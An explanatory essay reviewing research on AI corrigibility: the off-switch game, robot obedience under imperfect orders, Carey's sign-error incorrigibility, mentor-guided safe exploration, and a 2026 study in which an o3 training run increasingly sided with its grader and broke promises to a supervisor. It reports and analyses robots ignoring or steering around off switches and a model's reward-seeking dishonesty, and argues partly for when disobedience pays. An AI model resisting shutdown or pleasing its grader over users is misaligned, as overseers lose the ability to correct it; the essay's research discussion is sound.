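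Suppose the delivery robot is considering a short cut through a laboratory. It thinks there is a 70% chance that the short cut is useful, worth 10, and a 30% chance that it would ruin an experiment, worth −20. Going ahead is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for the person in the laboratory to decide, and that person knows the answer and chooses correctly, the average is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Waiting is worth 6 more than going ahead because the person's decision contains information that the robot lacks.

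Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad. If the person makes mistakes, whether the robot should wait depends on how often they make them. The next table assumes that the person is equally likely to make the wrong decision whether the plan is good or bad.

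| Robot's probability that the short cut is useful | Go at once | Wait, person always right | Wait, person wrong 10% of the time | Waiting pays if the person is wrong less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7.0 | 9.0 | 7.9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 2% |

A robot that is 99% sure its action is right will go ahead without asking a person who is wrong one time in ten. Whether it allows itself to be switched off depends on its estimate of its own goal and its estimate of the person's reliability, and the reliability estimate works as a trust weight.

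For a robot whose belief about the plan's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the advantage of waiting:

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the person lets the plan go ahead, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with the plan's true value, and Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. If lightning operated the switch, π′ would be zero and Δ could never be positive. A person's decisions do respond to the plan's value, and this matters more when the robot is more uncertain. (*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.)

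A robot should sometimes ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But a robot that is wrongly sure of itself would use the same calculation to ignore the switch. As an agent learns, its uncertainty about what the human wants (σ) shrinks, and so does its reason to defer to the human. Keeping it artificially uncertain makes it choose worse actions, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

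The game also makes the person's decision the only source of information about the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if there were other sources, the robot might do best to disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

### Gains from disobeying imperfect orders

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who gives an order at every step and a robot that decides whether to carry it out. The paper defines the robot's *obedience* as the probability that it follows the order, and its *autonomy advantage* as the average extra reward it earns compared with always obeying.

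Suppose a manager tells a robot each morning to use dock A or dock B. Dock A is better every day, but the manager mistakenly says B on 20% of mornings. An obedient robot uses the better dock 80% of the time. A robot that follows the most frequent order so far uses the better dock 94% of the time after five orders and 99% after eleven, but by then it disobeys about one order in five.

Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with the right model of the person can always do at least as well as one that obeys blindly. They also prove that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person never makes a mistake. The less rational the person is, the more the robot eventually gains over blind obedience, but the longer it takes to learn what the person wants.

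The proof depends on the robot's model. Suppose the manager never slips, and says B on the mornings when a lorry is blocking dock A. The robot's model doesn't include lorries, so from the same orders, 80% A and 20% B, it still concludes that A is always right. The obedient robot is then right every day, while the independent one is right only 80% of the time because it ignores the order to use B when A is blocked.

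Milli and colleagues simulated a person whose reward was a weighted sum of features. They gave some robots too few of these features and gave others extra, irrelevant ones. Robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have and could do worse than blind obedience. Robots with extra features obeyed more than necessary at first, but eventually gained the full advantage over blind obedience. A designer who is unsure what people care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

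Misjudging how rational the person is can be less serious. One type of robot uses maximum likelihood to estimate the person's goals, picking those that make the orders so far most probable. If it assumes the wrong amount of randomness in the orders, all the weights it estimates for those goals grow or shrink by the same factor, so the best action stays the same. The theoretically optimal robot, which also uses prior beliefs about the goals, doesn't have this protection.

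The maximum likelihood robot also obeys a first order whenever some set of goals in its model would make that order the best choice. Milli and colleagues turned this property into a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one separately, whether its model could explain it. If the model fails to explain too many of them, the robot keeps obeying. This robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when the model was complete. The test wouldn't help with the lorry, however, because "the manager prefers B" explains any single order to use B.

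### A sign error

The robots in these models may lack information, but they process what they have correctly. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asks what happens when they don't. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.)

In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The person knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and each is equally likely, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. One robot in ten has a programming error that turns the minus sign into a plus. It expects the risky action to be worth 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the person says and whatever it learns about θ. Even if the person gives perfect orders, the average result is

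0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05

Adding an off switch that the robot can ignore changes nothing, because a faulty robot has no reason to let anyone use it. If the designers hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the person can order the safe action and then order a shutdown. A working robot earns 1 before the shutdown makes any difference, a faulty one earns 0, and the average is 0.9.

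The fault rate is invented, and by the same arithmetic the average without a hard-coded switch would be positive if fewer than about 6% of robots were faulty. But the example shows why the earlier theorems don't protect against this failure. They assume that the robot draws the right conclusions about the person's reward from the evidence, and more evidence doesn't correct a sign error.

Carey also shows how the ten-order test can fail. Suppose a robot's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The person always takes the good one, so the robot predicts the person's choice perfectly and passes the test. It then takes the bad one for ever. If the good action were shutting down, the robot would permanently ignore instructions to shut down.

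Hard-coding isn't a complete solution either, because a faulty robot may avoid the places where the switch works. Designers could reward it for shutting down, but too large a reward makes even a working robot shut down for no reason. They could make the reward exactly what the robot would have received by carrying on, so that it has no preference. Then even the smallest benefit from avoiding the switch, such as being able to reuse its parts, would lead the robot to avoid it. Carey proposes a shutdown module small enough for people to verify its code, in a system with a slight incentive to keep the module. Carey considers this feasible but doesn't build one.

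### When a test can't be undone

In some states, an agent can't safely find out whether the guidance is right. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example. One action earns a reward of 1 at every step, and the other leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. If the agent doesn't know which is which, no algorithm can guarantee a good result. Most theory avoids the problem by assuming that every mistake is reversible or that the agent can start again.

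Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove how badly things go without that assumption. They consider agents that are guaranteed to end up acting as well as possible from wherever they are, in any environment that a computer could simulate. Such an agent can never stop trying things, because one more attempt at anything might turn out to bring maximal reward for ever. If an action has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is 0.7%. In the long run the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to reach whatever would destroy it. (The proof assumes that near-maximal reward for ever isn't really available.)

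The agent Mentee lets a mentor choose its exploratory actions and otherwise takes the action its current beliefs rate highest. The probability that it defers to the mentor depends on how much it expects to learn about the world and the mentor by watching, measured by how far its beliefs would shift. In a simple choice between two options, the information expected from one more try falls roughly in proportion to 1/n after n tries, so the rule resembles asking for advice when an option has been tried only a few times.

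Mentee must include the mentor's behaviour among the possibilities it considers from the start. People have to trust the mentor not to cause the disaster they fear, but the mentor doesn't have to be good at the task. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of Mentee handing control to the mentor falls to zero and that, in the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor. They tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid where about a fifth of the squares were traps that deducted 30 points per step for ever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over about 7% of its steps and outscored both the mentor and three agents that explored for themselves.

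These results show only that Mentee explores safely. When it acts on its own beliefs, it can still enter a trap that it has wrongly judged harmless.

Kosoy's agent is more restricted. It has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the adviser behaves. It acts on its own only if, under every hypothesis it still considers plausible, the adviser might have chosen the same action in that state. Otherwise it lets the adviser act. It can therefore improve on the adviser's choices, but only by choosing among actions the adviser might also take.

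Kosoy requires the adviser to be "sane", which means never entering a trap and taking the best long-term action with at least some small probability. Under that assumption, Kosoy proves limits on the agent's losses and on how often it hands over to the adviser. If the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead, the limit on handovers grows only tenfold, and the limit on its average loss per step falls to a tenth. A small chance of failure remains, because the agent discards unlikely hypotheses and may discard the true one. The proof covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, and the designer has to fix the planning horizon in advance.

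A sane adviser could choose the best action 1% of the time and otherwise pick at random among the other safe actions. Most of the trust-weighting methods described so far would almost ignore this adviser, which would be a serious mistake in a building with an open stairwell. An average over all the advice can hide how reliably an adviser avoids disasters, which is what matters there.

Neither agent checks whether its mentor is safe. If builders have removed part of a floor and the caretaker doesn't know, the caretaker isn't sane in Kosoy's sense, and the robot will follow the caretaker's route over the edge. Cohen and colleagues leave this check to whoever chooses the mentor, and suggest a pilot for flying and a surgeon for surgery.

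### Siding with the grader

Mentee and Kosoy's agent both receive a reward that is correct by assumption. A language model in training gets its reward from a *grader*, an automated process that scores its outputs, and the grader may not reward what users or developers want. As long as the grader rewards what users and developers both want, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of them it is following.

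Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the grader's preferences from users' preferences by changing what the model believed about each. They took four stages of one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training, and trained copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy might learn that the grader rewards double quotation marks in code while users prefer single ones, and another might learn the reverse. The documents described what the grader and users wanted, but never how a model behaved. The difference between the two copies' code then shows whose preference the model follows.

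On average over 14 coding tests, the model sided more with the grader at later stages, whether the grader was in conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, EU law. The results changed much less when the conflict was between two of those other parties. The shift towards the grader was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

Another experiment set honesty against finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed the tool to do its work. When the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, the late-stage model broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 40% for the early-stage model. When the documents swapped what the grader and the leaders wanted, the rates were 9% and 24%. So the late-stage model was more honest than the early-stage model when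 it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and an ordinary test under that belief would have rated it as an improvement.

Training changed how much each party's wishes counted to o3, which had a similar effect to a trust weight, though nobody programmed one in. This weight reflects whom the model tries to please rather than an estimate of who is right. Neither kind of quotation mark is more correct than the other, so o3 can't have sided with the grader because users were making mistakes, and the experiment is no evidence that models learn to detect human error. It does bear on the premise that the agent's measure of success is correct. If a model comes to treat the grader's score as success, it will treat a user who wants something else as a source of bad guidance.

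The evidence comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and doesn't cover the released o3. Training on the documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. To check the method on models with known loyalties, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of another model, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. The method identified the right party in nearly every case, but on three of the four tests its results showed the user-pleasing version slightly favouring the grader.

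### Advice and the instruction to stop

An agent should treat advice such as "go right" differently from an instruction to stop, even when both come from the same caretaker. Advice is evidence about which action is best, so the agent can combine it with other evidence. If the agent gives the advice the wrong weight, the next few trips may show the mistake. People most need to be able to stop the agent when its estimates are wrong, so whether it stops shouldn't depend on those estimates.

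Suppose a needless stop loses the robot a trip worth 14, and ignoring a necessary order to stop does 1,000 of damage. If the robot estimates both figures correctly, it should stop whenever the chance that the stop is necessary exceeds 14/1,014, or 1.4%. It would therefore nearly always obey, even if the caretaker were usually wrong. But if it mistakenly puts the damage at 100, the threshold rises to 12%. When the chance is 5%, it will drive on, and its average loss will be 36.7 greater than if it had stopped. Underestimating damage is also the kind of fault that might make someone shout "stop" in the first place.

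Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, does not leave the authority to override human guidance to the model's own judgement. Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that the code bars Microsoft's in-house models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page draft is meant to guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond.

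The case for such a rule comes mainly from Carey. The rule still works if the agent has the wrong goal, has the wrong model of people or underestimates the person giving the order, as long as the shutdown mechanism is sound. The agent also doesn't have to work out whether the person is mistaken or knows something it doesn't, which it often can't tell from their behaviour. And for a delivery robot or a chatbot, most unnecessary stops do little harm.

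Stopping can do serious harm in some settings. A car that stops dead on a motorway may cause the accident that someone was trying to prevent, and a ventilator that obeys a mistaken order may kill a patient. A fixed rule also has trouble with the toddler, and with a thief who gets hold of the controls. Designers can deal with much of this by deciding beforehand who may give the order and what stopping means, such as pulling over safely. Those decisions also rest on judgements about who is reliable, but people make them in advance, and a fault in the agent's goals can't change them. Sometimes an authorised person will still be wrong and the agent right, and the rule will do harm. That harm seems acceptable where stopping is nearly always safe and nobody can yet verify the agent's goals, but the argument is much weaker for the ventilator.

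Such a rule is also easier to write than to build into a model. If a developer teaches a language model to accept shutdown by rewarding it for doing so, the model may stop accepting shutdown when it believes something else is rewarded, just as the late o3 stage's honesty largely disappeared when the model believed that the grader rewarded something else. A control outside the model, such as the power to cut off its computing, doesn't depend on what the model has learned. But even an external control needs protection from a system that would gain by avoiding it. Carey's robots, for example, steer around their own off switch.
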